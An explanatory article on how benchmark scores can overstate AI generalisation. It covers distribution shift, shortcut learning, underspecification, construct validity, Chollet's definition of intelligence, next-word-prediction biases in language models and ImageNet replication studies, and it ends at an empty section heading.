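# Deep and shallow capability in AI systems: when benchmark scores overstate generalisation

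## What a benchmark score can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare AI systems in areas such as school mathematics, programming, science questions and image recognition. A score of 95% on a mathematics benchmark often means that the system can do mathematics of that kind, as people usually assume. But a system can also reach 95% because the test problems closely resemble the examples it learned from, and it may then do badly on problems that need the same mathematics but look different.

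A capability is deep if it still works on tasks that differ from the training examples but require the same skill, and shallow if it works only on tasks that closely resemble those examples. A benchmark score alone does not show which kind a system has, and researchers disagree about how much of what current systems do is deep. The disagreement matters in practice because most people want AI systems for tasks that appear in no benchmark.

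### How a benchmark is built

The modern benchmark goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, needed a way to judge whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, such as naming the handwritten digit in an image; a dataset, split into a training set and an evaluation set; a metric that turns a system's outputs into a number, such as the share of correct answers; and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by that number.

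Builders usually split their data at random, setting aside perhaps a tenth of it for the test. A model then trains on the rest, which means that an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Testing the model on the held-out tenth catches one that has only memorised its training examples, as long as the test contains no copies of them. It doesn't correct for the peculiarities of the collection, because a random split leaves them in both parts. For example, if every cow in the collection stands on grass, every cow in the test will too.

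Some notation helps here. Write f for the model, (x, y) for a task and its correct answer, and ℓ for a penalty that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error on the benchmark is the average penalty over its n test items:

empirical error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

People want this number as an estimate of the expected error, the average penalty over everything that the source of the tasks could produce. Statisticians call such a source a distribution. If P is the distribution behind the training examples, the expected error is

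R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from P.

Freiesleben and Zezulka say the estimate is sound when the model is independent of the test items, the items are drawn independently from the same distribution P, and there are enough of them. For example, a thousand items are enough to estimate a score near 94% to within about 1.5 points either way. A benchmark that meets these conditions does measure R(f, P), but P is the source of one particular collection of items.

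That source can be surprisingly narrow. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared scores on random splits with scores on newly gathered data from the same domain. On one language task, Google's BERT model reduced error by 80% relative to random guessing when tested on a random split, but by an average of only 45% on five new samples. The new samples had not been chosen to make the task harder or more unusual.

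### Tasks from the same source and from another

A task is in-distribution if it comes from the same source, by the same process, as the examples a system trained on. It is out-of-distribution if its source differs from that of the training examples in some stated way. We call this other source Q and the expected error on it R(f, Q). A low R(f, P) does not limit R(f, Q) without an assumption about how P and Q are related or how the model gets its answers.

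Suppose, for example, that P produces random sums of two two-digit numbers. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 such pairs, so each appears about twelve times in 100,000 random practice sums. One system stores every practice question with its answer and very probably ends up with a complete lookup table. Another learns the school method of adding column by column from the right and carrying. Both systems then score 100% on a test of 1,000 new sums, even though the test is an ample sample drawn independently from the same source.

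If Q then produces sums of two five-digit numbers, of which there are 8.1 billion, the lookup table has no entry for any of them and scores 0%. The column method scores 100%, as it would on fifty-digit sums. The two-digit test was accurate, because both systems have an expected error of zero on two-digit sums, and more testing on those sums would not have distinguished them.

The table worked because of coverage, meaning how densely the training examples fill the space of tasks. A hundred thousand examples are enough to cover the two-digit pairs many times over, but they would cover only about one in 81,000 five-digit pairs.

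With large language models, outsiders rarely even know what P was. These models train on huge amounts of internet text, and *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that an evaluator can neither know nor control what a given model has read. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to train a small model from scratch to get inputs that were certainly out-of-distribution. The model learned from TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, and was then tested on inputs with typing errors inserted. Those errors would not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the web.

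People can seldom check whether a task is "out-of-distribution" for a language model, so the label is usually a judgement about how similar the task is to the training data. In the blog post *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 concludes that generalisation is a continuous spectrum of how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. That seems right, so anyone making a claim about generalisation has to say which change from the training data they mean.

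### How a high score can hide a large gap

Few tests consist purely of familiar tasks or purely of unfamiliar ones. Let a be a system's accuracy on familiar tasks, b its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and q the share of unfamiliar tasks in the test. Then

score = (1 − q)a + qb.

Suppose a system's accuracy is a = 0.95 on familiar tasks and b = 0.40 on unfamiliar ones. On a benchmark where 2% of the tasks are unfamiliar, it scores 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.939. In a job where 30% of the tasks are unfamiliar, the same system scores 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785. The drop comes entirely from the larger share of unfamiliar tasks.

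The difference a − b is the generalisation gap, here 0.55, and the formula rearranges to score = a − q(a − b). The gap therefore lowers the benchmark score by only q times its size, about one percentage point out of fifty-five. A rival system with a = 0.94 and b = 0.89 also scores 0.939 on the benchmark, but in the job it scores 0.925, against 0.785 for the first system. The two would tie on a leaderboard, although the rival fails about one task in thirteen at work and the first system fails more than one in five. A larger benchmark with the same mix would not break the tie, because the two systems have the same expected score on it. Telling them apart requires reporting b, the score on unfamiliar items, separately.

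*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) examined three widely used sets of trivia-style questions. Annotators read the training questions most similar to each test question and marked any that were paraphrases with the same answer. According to the counts reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions, depending on the dataset, had a paraphrase in the training data, and 57.9% to 71.7% had an answer that appeared somewhere in it. A single accuracy figure on these datasets therefore averages over questions a model has in effect already answered and questions that are new to it.

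### Deep and shallow as matters of degree

A capability is deep with respect to a change in the tasks to the extent that accuracy holds up under that change, and shallow to the extent that accuracy falls. The generalisation gap for that change measures the fall. The same capability can be deep with respect to one change and shallow with respect to another. For example, the column method is not a lookup table, and its gap is zero for longer numbers, but it fails on most sums in base 8, where a carry comes at eight instead of ten, unless the system using it is told about the new base and can adjust.

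Researchers test several kinds of change, ordered very roughly from the smallest departure to the largest. The addition example extends to all of them.

| Change | What differs from training | For a system that adds |
|---|---|---|
| New items | Fresh examples of the same kind, in the same style | Two-digit sums that did not occur in training |
| New wording | Names, numbers or phrasing that should not matter to a competent solver | "Forty-seven and eighty-six make what?" |
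| New rules | A familiar-looking task under an unfamiliar rule | Sums in base 8 |
| New kinds of task | The solver has to find out what the task is | A puzzle on a grid of symbols that turns out to involve adding |
| Adversarially chosen items | Someone searches for failures and keeps what turns up | Sums with long chains of carries, if those cause errors |
| Real work | Nobody wrote the task in order to score it | A year of household accounts with receipts missing |

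A fresh test uses new items that match an existing benchmark and were either written after the model finished training or kept from its developers. A perturbation test alters existing problems in ways that should not matter. A novelty test requires the solver to work out rules designed to differ from anything in the training data. An adversarial test uses items found by searching for things that systems get wrong.

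Passing a high level in the table does not guarantee passing the lower ones. Routine office work may be closer to a model's training data than a contest puzzle is, and a model can cope with one change but fail on a similar one. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one dataset of sentence pairs and tested them on seven others. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. OPT 30B, an open model from Meta, got 96.1% on the dataset it had trained on and 86.0% on another general-purpose one. On PAWS, a dataset whose sentence pairs share most of their words, it got 49.7%, when guessing would get 50%.

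Boglioni and colleagues also calculated, at each checkpoint in training, how far a model's score on each unfamiliar test was above or below what its score on the familiar test would predict. Depending on the model, these differences either rose and fell together across tests or moved in opposite directions. The study covers a single task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so its numbers may not apply to the systems of 2026. Still, a good result on one unfamiliar test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

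### Shortcuts

Real models often learn a rule that works but differs from the one their designers intended, and they are seldom lookup tables. A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on the training and test data but is not what the task is about.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules fit this data perfectly: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to classify by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the stars and moons switched corners. People expect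 shape to be the rule, but nothing in the training data favoured it over the other two.

The same thing happens in medical imaging, where it matters more. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. They also describe BERT beating chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not".

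Their account sorts decision rules into nested groups. Some of all possible rules fit the training examples, and some of those also work on held-out examples from the same source. This last group contains both the intended rule and shortcuts, which only tests from a different source can tell apart. Educational researchers similarly distinguish surface learning, in which a pupil gets through a multiple-choice exam by memorising the chapter, from deep learning (unrelated to the neural-network term), in which the pupil can apply it to new problems. The pupil who memorises may well score higher on the exam.

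### Underspecification

Models trained in the same way on the same data can go wrong in different ways, which one would not expect if shortcuts were the only problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photographs of the ImageNet benchmark, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets chance details of training such as the starting values. On ImageNet's own test images the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points.

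The experimenters then heavily pixelated the test images. Average accuracy dropped to 19.7%, and the standard deviation across copies rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times what it had been. A copy's score on the clean images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. A larger model that had first trained on a much bigger image collection averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies' scores still varied about eight times as much on those images as on clean ones.

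D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model in which the early growth rate is β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate that difference, but not β and D separately. Cases grow by about 5% a day both with β = 0.55 and D = 2 and with β = 0.10 and D = 20, so the two settings fit the first weeks equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 0.4% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 15%. Which peak the fitted model predicts therefore depends on an arbitrary detail of the fitting procedure.

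The same researchers found this in language models too. They trained BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each version twenty times to a test of sentence similarity. All hundred resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But their associations between professions and gender followed US employment statistics to widely varying degrees, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. BERT is small by the standards of 2026, and retraining a frontier system fifty times would cost far too much. Whatever their size, though, models with equal scores on a test can behave quite differently outside it, and the only way to find out is to test that behaviour.

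### Performance and competence

Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. This is a sensible default for interpreting successes, but failures also need to be interpreted with caution.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes the distinction between performance and competence from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. A system can fail to show what it knows because something unrelated interferes. For example, babies expect unsupported objects to fall, so when they watch a puppet play, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They still drop their favourite toys because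 they lack control of their hands.

Machines have comparable handicaps. Some image classifiers confidently label a pattern of meaningless stripes "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "stripes". People given the same pattern and a short list of such labels tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict. For language models, the obstacle may be a rigid answer format, or a harness (the software that gives a model inputs, memory and tools during a test) that does not provide something the task requires.

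The distinction would be useless if it could excuse every failure, so Firestone's approach is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which makes a real lack of competence much more likely. For machines, Firestone cites a study in which nine image networks were tested on whether they could judge two shapes to be the same. All of them stayed at or near chance, although they could learn other relations, such as whether two objects touch. The networks were able to give the answer "same", and human limits such as blurry vision could not explain why people did better.

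A low value of b in the mixture formula may therefore mean that the system lacks the skill, or that something about the unfamiliar test keeps it from showing a skill it has. Failures that persist after the experimenter has removed the plausible obstacles are much stronger evidence that the skill is missing than failures on a first attempt.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long worried about such inferences because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's version, validity belongs to a conclusion drawn from the score, and bolder conclusions need more assumptions. Inferring the expected error on the same benchmark requires only the statistical conditions given earlier. Extending the conclusion to other benchmarks for the same task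 requires assuming that performance is robust across them. A claim about the task in general requires that the benchmarks represent it properly, and a claim about usefulness in a particular job requires that the metric reflect how serious different mistakes are there.

When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure, models did about 11–14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking therefore supports a conclusion about progress in image recognition that the error rates do not. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems takes the same view of rankings from the ImageNet years but doubts that they are as reliable for language models, since one model may rank higher only because it was better prepared for the test. A ranking is also of limited use to a buyer who needs to know whether a system will get 94% or 79% of the job right.

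For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They recorded the phenomenon each benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks and metric used to measure it, and the claims its creators made. Of the articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were of something whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". In 27.0% of cases, the creators chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

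These shares are approximate, but the general picture would hold even if they were off by a fair amount. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Two of the review's examples bear directly on depth. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American competition that forbids calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on them would not predict how well a model handles more awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, though they note that contamination (test items or their equivalents in the training data) has probably raised scores over time. They object to concluding that a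 model "reasons logically" because it solves these word problems, since GSM8K's problems alone do not support that conclusion.

The review gives equal weight to scores that are too low. Of the benchmarks, 21.1% required answers in a particular format, which a model can get wrong even when it has solved the problem. In one evaluation that the review cites, the experimenters ran the same tasks many times and found that the best scores came from answers the models rarely produced. The models were therefore competent at the tasks, but their usual performance didn't show it.

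One proposed remedy is to combine several benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and that many imperfect mathematics benchmarks together should give a better estimate of this than one. Psychologists do the same with questionnaires, checking that tests of one trait agree more with each other than with tests of other traits. Kearns found, however, that the "ability" that standard statistical methods extract from a large set of language-model scores tends to be the size of the model. Averaging also removes only errors that point in different directions. If the models have trained on material resembling all of the benchmarks, the scores will all be too high, and the average will be too high by about as much.

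## The view that high scores mostly reflect what training covered

Some researchers think that language models have usually trained on material resembling their benchmarks. In their view, a high score mainly shows that training included many similar tasks, and is weak evidence of how well the model would do on tasks that training did not cover.

### How data can stand in for ability

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building their own knowledge of the task into the program or by training it on more examples. Either method raises the score, but the system may be no better at other tasks.

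Chess is the classic case of built-in knowledge. In the 1970s many researchers expected a champion chess program to need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, because people use these abilities when they play. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves, but neither the program nor its methods were much use beyond similar board games. People with general abilities can learn chess, but Chollet writes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

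To show what data alone can do, Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. It works like the lookup table in the addition example, except that it can also handle inputs close to the stored ones. Each stored case helps only with situations very close to it, however many cases are stored. But with enough cases, the program can play the whole game well.

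In 2019 Chollet thought that the skill of deep-learning systems mostly reflected what their training covered. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet allowed that deep learning might turn out to generalise better than this, but held that high skill alone could never show it. One would also need to know what knowledge the system started with, how much data it used, and how much the test differed from that data.

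### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and builds those three quantities into the definition. He formalises it using algorithmic complexity. The complexity H(s) of a program s is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | k) is that length when k is given as input. If k contains most of the information in s, H(s | k) is small.

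The definition starts with a scope, the set of tasks that count, each with a weight for how much we value skill at it. For each task, let S be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the test. Priors are the share of S that the system contains before it practises:

P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S)

P is 0 for a system that starts with nothing relevant and 1 for one that starts with the whole solution. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly affects P.

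Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during practice, again as a share of the solution:

E = (1/H(S)) × the sum over practice steps of [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)]

Each step adds to the count only what the system does not yet know. Repetition therefore adds nothing if the system absorbed the information the first time. With a slow learner, the same information is counted again each time the learner needs it, so E can rise above 1.

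Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test departs from the practice. Let B be the shortest program that would have been perfect in practice. Then

G = H(S | B, starting system) / H(S)

Chollet's measure of generalisation difficulty is zero if the shortest program that fits the training data also passes the test. He gives an example where it doesn't pass, using labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true", and the shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the test point −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

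With w for the value of a task and θ for the required skill, the full definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of [w × θ × the expected value of G / (P + E)]

Courses of practice that do not get the system to the required skill count as zero in the expected value.

Suppose that two systems go through the same hundred practice steps, always succeed, and both score 95% on the test. Set w and θ to 1, and let both systems have P = 0.2 and G = 0.5. The fast learner absorbs the information immediately and has E = 0.8, while the slow learner needs the same information nearly five times and has E = 3.8. Their intelligence is then 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 and 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125. Their test scores are the same, although the fast learner is four times as intelligent by this definition. A third system that contained the solution from the start would have G = 0 and therefore an intelligence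 of 0, whatever its test score.

The same goes for tests that training covers completely. If the practice sums include every pair of two-digit numbers, any program that gets every practice sum right also gets every test sum right. G is then zero, and neither the lookup table nor the column method gets any credit.

No general procedure can compute H, so the formula can guide test design but cannot directly produce a score for a model. Chollet presents his definition as one useful definition among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Efficiency also differs from depth. The slow learner in the example needed far more practice, but what it learned works just as well on the test. The definition is relevant to deep capability only if systems that need dense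 training coverage also fail outside that coverage, as Chollet believed of the systems of 2019.

### The influence of next-word prediction

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derive more specific predictions from how language models are trained, reasoning as biologists do about animals. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text (autoregression), so one should expect them to be better at whatever is common in that text.

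This should hold in three respects. A model has seen more examples of common tasks, so it should do better on them. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. The reason comes from Bayes' rule, by which the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other message and P(output) should not matter. But a trained model estimates these probabilities imperfectly. If its estimate of P(input | output) is only ten times higher for the right message than for a wrong one, and the wrong one is a hundred times more common as text, the model will favour the wrong one by ten to one. McCoy and colleagues expected likely inputs to help too, but less than likely outputs, because how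 common an input is matters only when the task requires the model to have learned about that particular input.

They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks, including shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. They encoded 100 sentences from a news site with every shift from 1 to 25, told the model which shift it was, and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including 2, though a person who can shift letters by one place and by three can surely also shift them by two. The shifts 1, 3 and 13 were the three most common in C4, a large collection of web text.

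The results also matched the other predictions. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of improbable strings of words. It correctly encoded 21% of probable inputs and 11% of improbable ones.

GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time when asked for alphabetical order and 32% of the time when asked for reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times less common in C4. Ascending and descending order are mentioned at much more similar rates, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% when sorting numbers in those orders, so the difficulty was not in reversing the order itself.

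These results are good evidence because McCoy and colleagues measured how common the tasks were separately from how well the models did. The two didn't always match. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in C4. This may be because GPT-4's own training data had a different mix of shifts. The claim is only that some tasks are harder for language models than others of equal complexity, not that they are impossible. Asking the models to work step by step raised their decoding scores considerably, but they still did better with the common shifts.

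### What reasoning models did on the same tasks

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of their earlier tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. For example, GPT-4 had formed words from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. On the same two tasks, o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

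The probability of the answer still affected accuracy, which on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the experimenters made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted noticeably better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens (the units of text that models read and write) on second-letter than on first-letter words, although its accuracy was almost the same.

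*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on ciphers whose hidden message was a random string. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, decoded none of them at shifts of 3, 6 or 9. It often flagged its answers as possibly wrong because they were not English, and reached its token limit before giving a final one. DeepSeek's R1 flagged its answers for the same reason but decoded the string, then failed to encode one with a shift of 3. QwQ-32B's score of zero therefore understates its ability to shift letters, but flagging answers for not being English is an example of the bias towards probable text that McCoy and colleagues had predicted.

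Better instructions can narrow the gap further. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) used prompts that spelled out a strategy for the task. These helped most with the uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue from Z back to A. However, GPT-4o got worse with a shift of 10. Across these studies, rarer tasks are still harder for models, but the effect is much smaller with stronger models and better prompts, so GPT-4's near-zero scores from 2023 are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

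### Reasoning tied to knowledge and checking

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs novelty tests for AI. Its 2026 publications adapt the view to reasoning models. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) accept that these models can adapt to tasks some way from their training data, and compare the importance of this advance to that of the invention of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. But they hold that reasoning models can reliably automate a domain only if the model's original training text covers the domain well enough and the domain provides a signal that shows whether an answer is right.

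A model needs knowledge of the domain to produce promising attempts, and it needs the signal to tell good attempts from bad ones, whether during training or while it works on a problem. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, which is how Chollet and colleagues explain AI systems' gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and perfect score in a major programming contest that year. The explanation extends to AI proofs of open problems, since mathematicians have written a great deal and computers can check formal proofs. A new result is therefore not in itself evidence against the view. Collecting knowledge and building checkers is expensive, so the foundation expects automation to spread first to domains where it is profitable.

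The foundation also objects to the phrase "jagged intelligence", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used in 2024 for models' uneven performance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls it imprecise because models still depend on training for specific tasks, although that training now uses chains of reasoning about the tasks instead of the task data itself. The objection seems to be that "jagged" suggests a general ability with odd gaps. On the foundation's account, models do well where there is plenty of training material and a way to check answers, so the gaps should be predictable.

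In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 approaches to the foundation's puzzles and likewise concluded that reasoning "remains knowledge-bound". Part of their evidence was that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to solve 24% of the tasks. That evidence quickly became outdated. On the foundation's newest test, whose interactive puzzles come without instructions, the best systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September, and in *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December with a special test setup.

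### What the view predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations for different tests. The last column gives results that would be hard to reconcile with the view.

| Kind of test | Expected result | Evidence against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test | A small drop if the new items resemble the training data, and a large one if the model had stored the old answers | None from this test alone, since a good score also fits dense coverage |
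| Perturbation test | Lower accuracy when a change makes the wording, numbers or answer less common | Equal accuracy on common and rare versions that are hard enough to cause errors |
| Unfamiliar rules | Lower accuracy for rarer rules of equal complexity | Equal accuracy under all of them |
| Novelty test | Low scores until developers train on similar tasks | Human-level scores with no more practice than people need |
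| Adversarial test | Failures mainly where training examples are sparse | Failures that have nothing to do with coverage |
| Inspection of internals | Stored cases and rules that work only for part of the task | One procedure that handles familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike |
| Real work | Good results where knowledge is plentiful and answers are easy to check | Equally good results where neither is true |

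The view risks explaining any result, because outsiders rarely know what a model has read and can attribute any success to coverage and any failure to the lack of it. To test the view, researchers have to estimate coverage before seeing the score, or at least independently of it, as McCoy and colleagues did by counting ciphers in web text. The foundation has no comparable measure of when coverage is "sufficient", so its two conditions are harder to test.

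### Whether people are any different

The main reply is that human skill depends on experience too. Chess masters have practised for years, and most people would struggle with an unfamiliar cipher. McCoy and colleagues accept much of this in their 2023 paper. People do better on tasks they have trained on, and they often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the candle went to the daughter, because that meaning is more likely. In one study, bilingual people solved mathematics problems better in the language they had learned to do them in.

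McCoy and colleagues nevertheless expect experience to matter less for people, who can learn a cipher as an abstract procedure and then apply it to any shift. This is plausible, but they did not test people on the same tasks, and they say a firm conclusion would require it.

Chollet argues that the amount of experience matters. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine's skill may instead come from its engineers or from vast amounts of data. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to people and machines with similar starting knowledge, and measure how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill.

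One could object that evolution also gave people an enormous amount of training, but Chollet replies that evolution can pass on only a little information, about features of the world that stay the same for very long periods. He adopts a theory from developmental psychology in which people start with basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. A language model starts a new task already trained on much of the internet. If we treat that text as priors, it can add at most 1 to P + E, but if we treat it as experience, the total for a slow learner can be much larger. How efficient a language model looks therefore depends partly on whether we start counting experience before or after it trains on that text.

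*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and states that human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's own 2019 account, which describes human intelligence as highly specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. A more defensible claim is that people need much less new experience than machines to learn an unfamiliar task. Testing this claim requires controlling how much practice each side gets.

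## The view that scores track an ability that carries over

Other researchers agree that benchmark scores are often too high but think they still rank systems in roughly the right order. On this view, a model that beats another on a benchmark will usually beat it on less familiar tasks too, because both results depend on an ability that carries over. Some of the best evidence comes from image classifiers, since researchers can train thousands of them on known data and then test them all on data from a different source.

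### A second ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, and might have settled on designs that happened to suit those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by making a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure closely, taking Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same years and paying online workers to select those that showed a given object. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images.

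Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues put the loss at about five years of progress. The order hardly changed, though. AlexNet stayed in 64th place, and the best model slipped to third but was still within a tenth of a point of the new leader. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

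new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

For example, the line predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which had scored 78.3% on the old images and got 67.0% on the new ones.

Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with 1.11 points on the new one, a slope of 1.11. For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The ImageNet result suggests that years of tuning had not fitted the models to the old images. If they had, the most recent models would have gained less on the new images than on the old, and the slope would be below 1. A fixed penalty that lowered every model's new score equally is still possible, since it would not affect the slope.

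Recht and colleagues think the new images were just a little harder. They had recorded what share of workers selected each image, and used these shares to build three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. On the set with shares similar to those of the original images, accuracy averaged 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on the set limited to images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on the set of images that workers selected most often. The choice of images therefore moved scores by about 14 points, but the old scores still predicted the new ones along a straight line.

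In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images that the models found hardest. The new images therefore seem to be harder only for the models, which is a reason to be cautious about the models' original scores.

### Why the scores might fall on a line

Recht and colleagues show how a single skill could produce this pattern. Suppose that every classifier has a skill s and every image a difficulty τ, and that the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

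accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)].

Statisticians call the number inside the square brackets the probit of the accuracy. It increases linearly with s. The same is true on a second test with a different μ and σ, so if we plot each classifier's two probits against each other, all the classifiers fall on one line.

Suppose, for example, σ is 1 on both tests and the average difficulty rises from 0 on the old test to 0.5 on the new one. A classifier with a skill of 1.2 then drops from 80% to 69%, and one with a skill of 0.3 drops from 58% to 44%. As with ImageNet, both do worse, the order stays the same and the weaker classifier loses more.

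Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) derives a similar result by assuming only that a stronger model gets right most of what a weaker one gets right. Accuracies on the two tests must then lie close to a line unless the shift is large. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models satisfy this assumption, which would fail if each model had memorised a different set of answers.

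### How far the pattern extends

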